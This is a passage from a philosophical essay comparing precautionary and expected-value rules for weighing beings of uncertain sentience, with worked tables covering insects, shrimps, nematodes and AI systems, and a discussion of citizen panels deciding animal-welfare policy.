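Only the second donor's attitude lies between precaution and expected value. How close it comes to precaution depends on the function r. With r(q) = q², a being gets at most twice its expected weight, so a one-in-a-million chance of sentience counts as about two in a million. With r(q) = q<sup>10</sup>, a 10% chance counts as 65%. The precautionary rule is the extreme case, in which only the worst possibility matters.

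The second donor's attitude favours insects only because it is their suffering that makes the world bad. Suppose instead that nobody is suffering, and he can give 1 unit of pleasure to a human or 20 to the insects. Now the worse possibility is that the insects feel nothing, so helping them scores 0.2, and he chooses the human. Someone with this attitude has a strong reason to relieve suffering that insects may already feel, but less reason than an expected-value maximiser to create happy ants.

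In a commentary on Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they have different policy implications. Both donors could say they are erring on the side of caution.

### Humans, chickens and shrimps

Hayley Clatterbuck worked through a larger example in 2023, in Rethink Priorities' *The Risks and Rewards of Prioritizing Animals of Uncertain Sentience*. She compares three imaginary projects of similar cost:

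- Humans: 1,000 people each gain 40 units of welfare, for a total of 40,000.
- Chickens: a million chickens each gain 2 units, for a total of 2 million. They have a 90% chance of being sentient.
- Shrimps: 100 million farmed shrimps each gain 0.01 units, for a total of 1 million. They have a 10% chance of being sentient.

The scores in the middle column below cover the whole state of the world after each project, including the suffering of animals the project doesn't help, so they can be negative. Figures that account for risk use r(q) = q².

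| Project | Expected gain | Aversion to bad states of the world | Aversion to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 |
| Chickens | 1,800,000 | 650,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Shrimps | 100,000 | −980,000 | 10,000 |

(Clatterbuck's post gives 810,000 for the chickens in the last column, but her formula gives 0.9² × 2 million, or 1.62 million. The ranking is the same.)

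Shrimps rank above humans in the first two columns and below them in the third. Chickens rank first in all three because they are numerous and very likely to be sentient. With the other numbers unchanged, someone averse to making no difference would rank humans above chickens only if chickens had less than about a 14% chance of being sentient.

The humans' lead over the shrimps in the last column depends on the shrimps' assumed 10% chance of sentience, which Clatterbuck chose to give the humans a good chance of coming out ahead. The shrimps overtake the humans once their chance of sentience is above 20%, and she notes that Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate averages about 43%. At 43%, even a donor who strongly dislikes wasting her money should help the shrimps first.

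Large enough numbers can also outweigh this attitude. In the first donor's choice, 20 units of possible insect suffering counted for less than 1 unit of human suffering, but anything above 100 units would have counted for more. Squaring a small probability makes it much smaller but not zero, so a large enough population, or a large enough mountain, can still take priority.

Clatterbuck rejects the alternative of giving the same pain more weight in a human than in a shrimp. She finds it arbitrary, since nobody can say whether the multiplier should be 2, 10 or 100. But r(q) = q² is no less arbitrary, and she leaves open how to justify one function over another. A defender can at least say that a person's attitude to risk has to fit her other decisions. Anyone who picks a very steep function to give shrimps lower priority should also refuse to fund most medical research, which usually fails.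 A species multiplier has no such consequences for other decisions. *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (Clatterbuck and Fischer, *Ethics*, 2024) also discusses how to choose when sentience is uncertain.

### Paying to avoid the worst

The main objection to the second donor is that he does less good on average. Even if the insects had only a 3% chance of being sentient, he would help them, giving up 1 unit of certain relief for an expected 0.6. His attitude therefore passes Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's test for a distinctively precautionary rule. If he made thousands of independent choices like this, he would almost certainly relieve less suffering than someone who maximized expected value.

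A risk-averse person's best reply is that he can't rely on good and bad results averaging out over the long run, because insects, like nematodes, are probably either all sentient or all not. But this doesn't show that he should care more about neglecting sentient beings than about wasting help on beings that aren't sentient. A critic can object that he left a human to suffer in order to do something that had a 97% chance of achieving nothing.

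### Wanting to make a difference

Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist called Jane, who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks insects have a 1% chance of being sentient, but there are enough of them that helping them has the higher expected value. Many people would object that she is almost certainly achieving nothing with money that could have fed children.

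Hilary Greaves and colleagues, whose objection Clatterbuck discusses, think this protest confuses two concerns. A person who is averse to making no difference wants to be the cause of something good. This might give her life more meaning, but it is a preference about herself. If she cares about the world, she should want it to be as good as possible. Clatterbuck replies that we can object to Jane's choice without being involved in it. Jane's gift improves only about ten out of a thousand ways the future could go, and we might think it matters how many futures improve as well as by how much.

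The reply shows that a bystander can share the attitude, but not that the attitude works well when many people have it. Suppose 20 donors can each relieve either 1 unit in a human or 20 units in insects, with a different kind of insect for each donor. Each kind has an independent 10% chance of being sentient. If all the donors are averse to making no difference, each helps a human, and together they relieve 20 units. If they all choose insects, there is an 88% chance that at least one kind is sentient, and they relieve 40 units on average. The same function, applied to their gifts as a group, gives the insects a score of about 25 and the humans 20, so the donors' separate choices lead to a result that their own attitude ranks lower.

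A single donor can use the same effect by spreading her money. Clatterbuck's example is Shane, who won't bet on shrimps alone but might divide his donation between shrimps, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms. If each has an independent 10% chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one is sentient is 41%. Dividing the 20 units equally among five such kinds raises their score from 0.2 to about 0.7, still below the human's score of 1. Spreading the money helps only if the chances are at least partly independent, as they may be if sentience evolved separately in several lineages.

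A different objection is that this attitude can lead to paralysis, as a commenter suspects in the online discussion *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*. Almost anything we do has side effects on huge numbers of small animals, and those effects could be bad. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* gives the example of bird-safe glass, which could save over a billion birds a year from dying in collisions with windows. Many of these birds would eat invertebrates, and nobody knows how much better or worse off the invertebrates would be as a result.

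Suppose the glass does 1 unit of good for the birds, and its effect on invertebrates is equally likely to be 10 units good or 10 units bad. The total difference is then either 11 or −9, which scores

−9 + 0.5² × 20 = −4.

Doing nothing scores zero because it makes no difference, so the donor who was afraid of having no effect should now choose it. The same will be true of most large projects.

The commenter suggests "bracketing" as a partial solution, which means ignoring any group when we have no idea whether we are helping or harming it. We would then judge the glass by its effect on birds. Another participant doubts that we are ever completely clueless, since there is always some chance of sentience. But even if insects might be sentient, we may have no idea whether being eaten sooner is good or bad for them, and that is enough for bracketing to apply. Cases where we have weak reasons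 on both sides are harder. Rethink Priorities adds that inaction is also a choice, and that wild animals are almost certainly not as well off as they could be.

### Unknown probabilities

So far we have treated each chance of sentience as a single number. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, as distinct from low ones. Clatterbuck illustrates it with a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and costs $5 if it lands tails. Matt has watched the coin land a thousand times, about half of them heads. Pat knows nothing about the coin, so for all she knows it always lands tails. If they had to name a probability of heads, both would say one half, which gives the bet an expected value of $2.50. But Pat might reasonably prefer a guaranteed $1, while Matt takes the bet.

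Our credences about animals differ in the same way. We have good evidence that chickens are likely to be sentient, but we are unsure what probability to assign to the sentience of mealworms and nematodes. Clatterbuck concludes that ambiguity aversion favours helping humans and other animals whose sentience is better established, or paying for research on the rest. Holden Karnofsky, whom she cites, worries that expected value rewards ignorance, because a vague estimate of a charity's impact can leave room for an enormous benefit that better evidence might rule out.

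Clatterbuck doesn't give a formal model of ambiguity aversion. A simple way to model it is to judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Suppose the insects' chance of being sentient could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. A donor who applies this rule to the difference she makes uses 1%, so helping the insects is worth only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 units, less than the 1 unit from helping the human, and she helps the human. A donor who applies it to the state of the world uses 30%, so helping the human leaves an expected 6 units of suffering while helping the insects leaves 1, and he helps the insects. Clatterbuck's conclusion therefore depends on applying the aversion to the difference we make.

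The width of the range matters as much as its middle. If a study narrowed the range to between 9% and 11%, both donors would help the insects, because even at 9% helping them is worth 1.8. The donor who wanted to be sure of making a difference would give the insects more weight than before, even though the average probability would have fallen from 15.5% to 10%.

If a machine's chance of sentience could be anything from zero to 100%, the first donor would give it no weight and the second would treat it as certainly sentient. McClelland argues that if we can't judge how likely a machine is to be conscious, we can't make our precautions proportionate to the risk. Ambiguity aversion gives a verdict in such a case, but only an extreme one. Carranza Pinedo's *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements* (2026), forthcoming in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, addresses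 what precaution should do about uncertainty in the judgements themselves.

A less extreme option is to treat several ways of choosing as permissible. Rethink Priorities describes a project that will either raise or lower the total welfare of wild animals by 100 units, with a chance of success somewhere between 35% and 67%. Averaging the two ends gives a 51% chance and an expected gain of 2 units, so an expected-value maximiser goes ahead. But the project has an expected loss of 30 units at 35% and an expected gain of 34 at 67%. E-admissibility permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so we may either go ahead or not. This avoids false precision, but it gives no guidance when the best option depends on which probability we use, which is when people want it.

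Critics object that ambiguity aversion makes people refuse bets they should take. If Pat doesn't know a coin's bias and judges each bet by its worst possible probability, she will refuse a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. She will also refuse the reverse bet, although taking both would earn her $5 however the coin landed. She can answer that she would accept the two together, because the combination involves no unknown probability. This answer works when both bets are offered at once, but it is less help to a foundation that considers insects one year and snails the next, and turns each down without noticing that the two gifts together would have been much safer.

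The first donor's version also penalises little-studied animals such as fleas. The usual reply is that ambiguity aversion gives us a reason to study them, which would narrow the range. That works for fleas if someone funds the studies. But if McClelland is right that no experiment can show whether a machine is conscious, research won't narrow the range for machines, and their penalty will be permanent.

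## One list of beings under every combination of rules

The table below compares the four combinations of rules by applying each to the same six beings, with the threshold t set at one in a thousand. The credences and welfare capacities are illustrative round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple and are not meant as estimates.

| Being | Credence (p) | Welfare capacity (w) | Precaution, no threshold | Precaution, with threshold | Expected value, no threshold | Expected value, with threshold |
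|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Crab | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Nematode | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Plant | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0000005 | 0 |

Each weight applies to a harm or benefit of the same relative size, such as an hour of the worst pain the being could feel. Using a single figure for w assumes "valence symmetry", roughly the view that equally intense pleasures and pains matter equally. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* lists this among the controversial but plausible assumptions behind its figures. Someone who thinks agony matters more than equally intense joy would need separate figures for pains and pleasures.

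Dividing 1 by a being's weight gives the number of such beings that equals one human.

| Being | Number equal to one human under precaution | Number equal to one human under expected value | How many times larger the second number is (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Crab | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Ant | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Nematode | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Plant, if it counts | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |

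The threshold excludes only the plant, because the credence that it is sentient, one in 2,000, is half of t. No number of plants then counts as much as one human. Under both weighting rules, the moral circle contains the other five beings with the threshold and all six without it.

Without a threshold, weights vary far more under expected value, where the highest is 2,000,000 times the lowest, than under precaution, where it is 1,000 times the lowest. Precaution ignores differences in the probability of sentience, so the plant and the nematode get the same weight even though the plant is only a quarter as likely to be sentient. It still counts differences in welfare capacity, so a crab gets ten times the weight of an ant.

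### What a flat circle would take

To make the circle flat, we would have to add the claim that all sentient beings have the same welfare capacity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list a similar claim among the views Sebo thinks might be correct. On this view, the best possible life for an elephant carries no more moral weight than the best possible life for an ant, if both matter at all. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if we also give equal interests equal consideration across species, we should steer a runaway trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants.

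If every being has the same welfare capacity (w = 1), two ants outweigh the stranger under the precautionary rule. Under expected value they weigh 0.2, because each has a 10% chance of being sentient, and it would take 11 ants to outweigh the stranger. With the welfare capacities in the table, two ants weigh 0.02 under precaution and 0.002 under expected value. We would therefore sacrifice the stranger for two ants only if we assumed equal welfare capacities and used a rule that doesn't discount ants for our doubts about their sentience.

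### From individuals to groups

A group can rank very high even when each of its members ranks low. The next table applies the same weights to five groups, with one human as the unit. Its figures are based on a million nematodes and 250 wheat plants per square metre.

| Group | Expected value | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A village of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A shed of 25,000 chickens | 6,750 | 7,500 |
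| A colony of 10 million ants | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion nematodes in a hectare of soil | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2.5 million wheat plants on the same hectare, no threshold | 1.25 | 2,500 |

The precautionary and expected-value rules rank the first four groups in the same order, which is the reverse of the individual ranking. They differ only in the size of the gaps and in how they treat the wheat. Without a threshold, the precautionary rule ranks the wheat above the village, while the expected-value rule gives it little more weight than one villager.

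Sebo and Long worry that if we include invertebrates and AI systems and set priorities by the numbers, we may put them ahead of vertebrates and humans, even though some of them may feel nothing. They suggest three ways to limit this effect: a low threshold, weights that depend on probability and welfare capacity, and the reminder that morality involves more than adding up harms and benefits. The table already includes the first two, except for the wheat, and the village still comes last among the groups that pass the threshold. Putting the village first on these inputs would require the third, or a limit on adding up.

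### Moving the threshold

Raising or lowering t by a factor of ten changes the circle as follows.

| Threshold | Beings that count |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | All six |
| 1 in 1,000 | All except the plant |
| 1 in 100 | Human, chicken, crab and ant |

The circle changes only when t passes one of the credences on the list. Nothing on the list has a credence between 0.2% and 10%, so setting t at 1% or 5% gives the same circle. But a small increase in t, from 0.15% to 0.25%, excludes nematodes.

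For a single nematode, that decision matters much more under precaution, where a weight of 0.001 is at stake, than under expected value, where the weight is 0.000002. But the hectare of soil contains 10 billion nematodes, so raising t to one in a hundred removes weight equal to that of 10 million people under precaution and 20,000 under expected value. Someone who weighs by expected value can usually leave t vague, but not when a group this large has a credence close to t.

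Lowering t to one in 10,000 means the wheat counts again. It adds 2,500 to the hectare's total under precaution and 1.25 under expected value, both tiny compared with what the nematodes in the soil add. The farmer could ignore the wheat under either rule if the choice affected the wheat and the nematodes to a similar degree.

### Changing the credence in ants

Suppose new evidence raises p, the probability that ants are sentient, from 0.1 to 0.5. The number of ants that equals one human then falls from 1,000 to 200 under the expected-value rule but stays at 100 under the precautionary rule.

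Ants and crabs now have the same credence, so both weighting rules give one crab the weight of ten ants. The two rules give the same relative weights to any two beings with equal credences, because the discount for doubt is the same for each and cancels out.

A change of this size can reverse a decision. Say a charity can spare either 100 chickens or 10,000 ants the same relative amount of suffering.

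| | Chickens | Ants, p = 0.1 | Ants, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 27 | 10 | 50 |
| Precaution | 30 | 100 | 100 |

The rules disagree at the original credence, so the charity apparently has to settle which one is right. At the higher credence, both rules favour the ants. Expected value switches from the chickens to the ants when p rises above 0.27.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether ants' probability of sentience is above or below 0.27. Rethink Priorities' technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives them an average probability of 0.30, with a range from 0.03 to 0.58. At that average, the ants would narrowly win under the expected-value rule, 30 to 27. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond human minds*, the insect researcher Meghan Barrett declines to give a sentience score because the error bars are so large that it would be "almost a meaningless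 number".

The way Rethink Priorities reached 0.30 supports her caution, because the figure depends mostly on three researchers' initial credences, which averaged 0.33 for ants. The team then adjusted these according to how many relevant traits ants have, compared with how many appear in unconscious human processes. It deliberately dampened the adjustment, by an amount described in the note as "somewhat arbitrary".

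For nematodes, the same note gives an average of 0.068 and a median of 0.004, while the table uses an illustrative 0.002. With the illustrative welfare capacity unchanged, one human equals about 15,000 nematodes using the average, 250,000 using the median and 500,000 using the table's figure. The expected-value rule requires the average, so using the median instead would underestimate the nematodes' value by a factor of 17.

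The illustrative welfare capacity of a nematode is even less certain. If it were proportional to neuron count, it would fall from one thousandth to about 3.5 billionths. The hectare of nematodes would then count for 0.07 of a person under expected value, instead of 20,000 people, and for 35 people under precaution, instead of 10 million. For nematodes, the choice between these two guesses about welfare capacity changes the result by a factor of nearly 300,000, compared with 500 for the choice between the two weighting rules.

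### Adding an AI system

A machine modelled on an animal is a fairly easy case. In *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, an extract from his book in Literary Hub, Sebo imagines twenty elephants and twenty million ants. Half the animals of each kind are made of carbon and half of silicon, and we can treat only one of the four groups. He asks which animals have more to lose if they die.

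Suppose that a silicon ant would have the same welfare capacity as an ordinary ant, and that the only extra doubt is whether anything made of silicon can feel. If we put the chance that it can at one in 200, a silicon ant's credence is the ordinary ant's 0.1 × 0.005, or one in 2,000. Under expected value without a threshold, ten million silicon ants then have a weight of 50 and rank above ten ordinary elephants, which have a weight of only 10 even if each counts as much as a human. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the silicon ants have no weight and rank below the elephants. The ordinary ants come first under both rules, with a weight of 10,000, so they are the group to treat. Both rules can rank the silicon ants because we can use the ordinary ant's welfare capacity for w.

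A language model has no animal counterpart from which to take that figure, and people also disagree about p. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, note that experts disagree about how likely AI consciousness is, and even whether it is possible. Some hold that only living things can be conscious, and anyone certain of this would set p at zero.

Using a model of consciousness, Shiller and colleagues estimated the probability that the language models of 2024 were conscious at between 2% and 57%, depending on which of 13 stances one accepts. Averaging the stances gave 8%, but they decline to endorse that figure because it depends so heavily on the starting probability of one in six.

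Their result for ELIZA, an early chatbot, shows how much this can matter. They ended up giving it a 0.6% chance of being conscious. If we treated that as its chance of sentience, ELIZA would pass a threshold of one in a thousand, with three times the credence given to the nematode in the table. If the team had started at one in a thousand, the same strength of evidence would have left ELIZA at about one in 20,000, far below the threshold.

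Suppose informed people's credence that an AI system is sentient ranges from one in 10,000 to one half, and their estimates of its welfare capacity range from 0.001 to 10. A capacity of 10 allows for a machine that could feel much more than we can. The table shows what we can conclude from each combination of rules, with t set at one in a thousand.

| Combination | Does the system count? | Weight if it counts |
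|---|---|---|
| No threshold, precaution | Yes | 0.001 to 10 |
| No threshold, expected value | Yes | 0.0000001 to 5 |
| Threshold, precaution | Unclear | 0.001 to 10 |
| Threshold, expected value | Unclear | 0.000001 to 5 |

Only the no-threshold rule settles whether the system counts, and its answer won't persuade someone who sets p at zero. No combination gives a usable weight. We can apply precaution without p, but we still need w. On these figures, one human equals between 0.1 and 1,000 systems under precaution, and between 0.2 and 10 million systems under expected value without a threshold.

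Agreement on one of the two inputs would help more under some rules than others. If everyone agreed that a sentient version of the system would have a human's capacity for welfare, precaution without a threshold would give the system a weight of 1, while its weight under expected value would still range from 0.0001 to 0.5. If everyone's credence that the system is sentient fell between 2% and 57%, the threshold rule would clearly include it, but neither weighting rule would determine how much it mattered.

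The number of systems is also uncertain. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller predicts it in two ways, from how widely people will adopt AI for various uses and from trends in chip production. He counts systems whose observable traits, such as agency, personality and intelligence, make them natural candidates for moral consideration whether or not they feel anything. If there were 100 million systems like the one above, the expected-value rule without a threshold would count them together as as few as 10 people or as many as 500 million.

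We can still favour a change that requires no sacrifice and could only make the system better off, because any weight above zero supports it. But we can't use these inputs to say how much human welfare to give up for such a change.

### Repeating the exercise

Like the four rules, the procedure below assumes that sentience is enough for a being to matter. The question of which policies we can achieve and sustain comes afterwards. *The ant you can save*, an essay in Aeon, also treats that as a separate, practical question.

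1. List each group that the decision affects, with its size and how much each member stands to gain or lose, as a share of its welfare capacity.
2. Write down a low, a middle and a high value for p and for w. Check that the source for w hasn't already multiplied it by p, as many published welfare ranges have.
3. Choose a threshold, or none, and drop any being whose credence is below it.
4. Multiply the size of each group by the share at stake and by the weight of one member. Do this once with w as the weight and once with p × w.
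5. Repeat the calculation with each input at its low and high values, changing one at a time.

If the verdict changes when we switch rules but not when we vary the inputs, it depends on the rule. More often, changing an input also reverses the verdict. It then helps to work out the value at which this happens and ask whether anyone could tell if the true value is higher or lower. For the choice between chickens and ants, that value was a credence of 0.27, well inside the published range of 0.03 to 0.58, so the charity would learn more from better evidence about ants than from a better argument about precaution.

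A range that includes t is another warning, especially for a large group or under the precautionary rule. So is an estimate that changes greatly with its starting point, as ELIZA's does. Precaution multiplies a being's weight by 1/p. If the range for w is wider than that factor, our ignorance about how much the being could feel matters more than the choice between the two weighting rules.

Sometimes the verdict doesn't change. *The ant you can save* opens with an ant struggling in a puddle. A passer-by could rescue it by tipping in a leaf. The ant passes all three of the thresholds tested above and the rescue takes only a moment, so the passer-by has a good reason to stop whether the ant has a hundredth or a thousandth of a person's weight.

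## Choosing a rule for a given decision

The passer-by can save the ant without choosing between the rules, because they all lead to the same choice. When the rules conflict, a person could apply one of them to every decision, but several philosophers prefer to combine them.

### Three ways to combine the rules

Sebo sets the threshold for moral consideration no higher than a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, which keeps people from ignoring a being merely because they doubt that it is sentient. A being that meets the threshold gets at least some consideration, which may mean a precaution now or only more research. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, he also proposes giving priority to beings that are more likely to matter, other things being equal, which keeps things that aren't sentient from displacing beings that are.

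In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, however, Sebo insists only on the bar and leaves open whether beings more likely to be sentient merit more consideration. This makes it easier to agree on a moral circle, but agreeing that ants are in it doesn't help a charity choose between ants and chickens. Favoring the likelier beings "other things being equal" doesn't settle every choice either. If a rescuer can save either 101 beings that are unlikely to be sentient or 100 that are likely to be, other things aren't equal, because the first group is larger. If likelihood only breaks ties, it can't decide this case, and the rescuer has to discount by probability, as the expected-value rule does.

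Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, argues that precaution should provide basic protections for animals even when we are unsure whether they are sentient. Probabilities are more relevant when we need to weigh the good and bad consequences of different options carefully. This division avoids the worst results of using either rule for everything. Animals can get minimum protection without a reliable probability of sentience, and we don't have to treat a 1% chance of sentience as a certainty when deciding which of two groups will be harmed.

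Deciding which protections are basic is difficult because all of them cost something. Stunning a crab before slaughter seems basic, while a veterinary check for every farmed cricket does not. The division works best if a protection counts as basic only when it is worth its cost at every plausible value of p.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, looks for an approach that people could carry out. He thinks precaution is too demanding. If we had to treat every AI system of uncertain sentience as able to suffer, building large language models might be wrong, and so might much of future AI research. He therefore prefers to weight a system's interests by the probability that it is sentient. This approach also ranks actions by how much expected suffering they prevent. If stopping all AI research ranked first but nobody could achieve it, we could move to the next action.

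Dung would get the probabilities from a deliberating group, made up mostly of scientists with varied specialisms and theoretical commitments. Their only task would be to estimate how likely each kind of system is to be sentient, and they would have to state their reasons so that others could check them. If an expert gave a system a 20% chance partly because she misunderstood how it works, we could give her estimate less weight or try to work out what it would have been without the mistake.

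Dung accepts that this procedure makes our uncertainty explicit without reducing it. If the experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, the system's expected weight would vary by a factor of 200. He also sets fanaticism aside as a general objection to expected value, although he thinks trillions of artificial minds might one day suffer. A trillion systems, each with a human's capacity for welfare if sentient, would together have the weight of 1,000 people even if their chance of sentience were one in a billion. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to add a threshold to Dung's proposal.

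### Who decides

Under Birch's proposal, experts decide whether a being is a sentience candidate, estimate how far each possible precaution would reduce the risk, and say how confident they are. Legal experts remove any option that would violate an absolute right, such as the right not to be enslaved. A panel of randomly selected citizens then uses the PARC tests to decide which of the remaining options is proportionate, without having to decide whether, for example, crabs can feel pain.

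Birch wants to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". A zoologist knows more than a bus driver about a crab's nervous system, but she has no special authority on how much risk of crab pain to accept for cheaper seafood. Birch thinks a democracy should resolve such conflicts of values democratically. He prefers panels to referendums because the questions are technical. He also prefers them to the normal work of parliaments because elected politicians have too little incentive to give these questions sustained attention. A panel would have at least 150 members, deliberating in groups of 10 to 25. It could recruit people whose perspective is missing, such as someone who has recovered from a disorder of consciousness.

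Whoever draws up the list of options has a lot of power over the result. Birch found that experts had chosen the options for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and had apparently left out radical ones such as the Green Party's carbon tax of £500 a tonne. He proposes publishing the list well before a panel meets and letting interested groups force the panel to consider other feasible options.

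Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that so many people could each get a proper hearing, although Birch's small groups would help. They also doubt that ordinary citizens could learn enough of the science or that enough would serve, since each policy and each kind of being would need its own panel.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's more serious objection is that even a perfectly run panel would be made up of humans, who would probably protect tradition and established human interests. Birch would let the panel decide whether to add representatives for animals or AI systems. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine giving the decision instead to a visiting alien who knows our science and ethical theories and weighs the interests of every possibly sentient being on Earth. They think it far from clear that the alien would give humans as much priority as a panel would. But the obvious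 alternatives, leaving the decision to politicians, scientists or a general vote, don't appeal to them either.

Dung's argument against simply following a group's recommendation adds to this objection. People's right to govern themselves is one reason to accept a democratic decision. But machines and crabs have no part in a panel's decision, so a vote can't legitimize any suffering it permits them to undergo. A panel may have the authority to decide what citizens should give up for crabs, but for the crabs' sake it also has to make good decisions.

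In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, Adenitire (2026) objects to Birch's search for principles that people with very different ethical views can all accept. He thinks this risks reducing protection to the least that any of them would agree to, especially since Birch includes academic views that deny animals any moral status. Adenitire thinks animal rights would offer stronger protection, but admits they are less likely to be adopted.

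In *Sentience and society*, Wandrey and Halina question the division between experts and citizens, arguing that Birch doesn't take enough account of the values already present in science. For example, how much evidence we should require before calling a prawn a sentience candidate depends partly on how bad it would be to overlook a sentient animal. If experts set that standard, they make a value judgement before the panel meets.

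In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, Birch (2025) replies to them and to the philosopher Tim Bayne. He says his book is about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a "pragmatic line" between the sentient and the non-sentient. If the line is pragmatic, we should expect values to affect where it goes. Experts could deal with this openly by showing the panel which animals would join or leave the list under a lower or higher standard of evidence.

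In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) answers critics of an article in which he applied Gandhi's ethics to insects. One of them, Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, thinks that even insects have robust rights. As Birch reports her argument, such rights can conflict, so an important human interest may sometimes prevail. He replies that a single aphid hardly ever seriously threatens anyone's food supply; only large numbers do. If we let farmers kill every aphid because of the damage they do together, we are not treating each one as having a right to life. So he thinks we have to look for another way to take insects seriously.

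Birch also insists that people who promise to reduce harm "as far as possible" should say what they think outweighs the harm that remains. He concedes that Gandhi's principles condemn much of the modern industrial economy. He would like this conclusion to be false but sees reasons it might be true. A panel of citizens would be very unlikely to reach it.

### When the verdict is unwelcome

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that, given recent developments in animal science and computing, certain common ethical principles imply that humans deserve far less priority than they now get. One of them (they don't say which) is tempted to accept this conclusion, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles.

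The case for accepting it is that our intuitions about who matters may be unreliable. In the 1970s, American doctors often operated on babies without anaesthesia, because many doubted babies could feel pain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that moral intuitions may mislead us about unfamiliar beings, much as our sense of how a thrown rock moves would mislead us about light near a black hole. We also have an interest in concluding that humans come first.

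Sebo ends his book with a thought experiment that swaps our position with that of digital minds. In it, you are born into a future where digital minds hold power and don't know whether biological minds matter. You would probably not want them to rely on what seemed obvious to them.

Anyone who accepts the radical result should be frank about its implications. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Sebo's practical advice is too mild for his principles. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they write, advising humans to prioritise themselves a little less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. Sebo thinks radical long-term goals and moderate next steps have different, useful roles. He says that he too would set aside plants, microbes and current AI systems if advising governments on animal welfare law today.

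The case for revising the principles is that we may be more certain of the verdict they rule out than of the principles themselves. For example, someone may be surer that she should save her neighbour from a runaway trolley than that small harms always add up. She can then infer that at least one of the principles is wrong, even if she can't yet say which. Doubts about intuition count against the principles as well as her verdict, because our belief in the principles also rests partly on intuition.

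The radical result also requires several claims to be true together. Sebo takes seriously the views that insects matter, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that the value of lives adds up, and that equal interests count equally across species and time. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that the combination may not be a serious possibility even if each view is. If each view had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. But that isn't negligible, and someone who wouldn't ignore a 6% chance of sentience needs a reason to ignore a 6% chance that these views are all true.

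Accepting the result could also mean that people die for no benefit, if we move money from hospitals to insects and insects feel nothing. The expected-value rule already accounts for this risk through p, but not for the chance that we are wrong to add up tiny harms. That chance is a reason not to sacrifice people when the calculation only narrowly favours insects. But if we reject the result and insects do suffer, vast numbers of them will go on suffering while we wait for better arguments.

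We can partly test for bias by removing humans from the example. Suppose the trolley will hit either an elephant or two ants. If we still think we should save the elephant, a preference for our own species can't be the whole explanation, though we might be biased towards animals that are large or resemble us.

Whether to accept an unwelcome verdict also depends on the assumptions behind it. People who eat chicken may be reluctant to accept that farmed chickens deserve much better treatment, but they should accept it, because it requires only a high chance that chickens are sentient and a moderate capacity for suffering. The verdict that a rescue team should save a mountain instead of a climber depends on a one-in-a-quadrillion credence that the mountain is sentient. Nobody can check that number, so it is more reasonable to doubt the calculation.

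Insects fall between these cases. Birch takes from Gandhi the idea of "lived equilibrium", in which communities test principles by trying to live by them and revise those that fail. For example, Gandhi tried several times to give up milk but became ill each time. Similarly, a government could pay for less painful insecticides in one region before it considered taking large sums from hospitals. It would learn how much the change burdened people, though not whether insects felt the difference.

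### Slaughter rules for crustaceans

A legislator deciding whether to require stunning before crabs and lobsters are killed needs a yes-or-no answer. A precautionary rule with an evidence threshold suits this decision, because the protection is cheap and applies to many animals at once. Fischer and colleagues say precautionary frameworks are meant to help us decide when a risk is large enough to act on. An expected-value rule would usually give the same answer, because stunning costs little compared with the suffering it may prevent.

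The law should name the protected animals and make it easy to add others. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Birch advised against writing criteria for sentience into law, because the science is developing quickly and applying the criteria takes subtle judgement.

Claiming that the law had shown lobsters to be sentient would misuse precaution. Browning and Birch, in *Animal sentience*, recommend precautionary thinking for policy but a different approach for science, where researchers need to separate conscious from unconscious processes. Giving lobsters full weight when dividing a budget between them and chickens would also be a misuse. A legislator who considers stunning year after year without deciding misuses the rule by doing too little, since Birch's second principle requires a policy decision even when people reasonably disagree about what is proportionate.

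### A gift to chickens or shrimps

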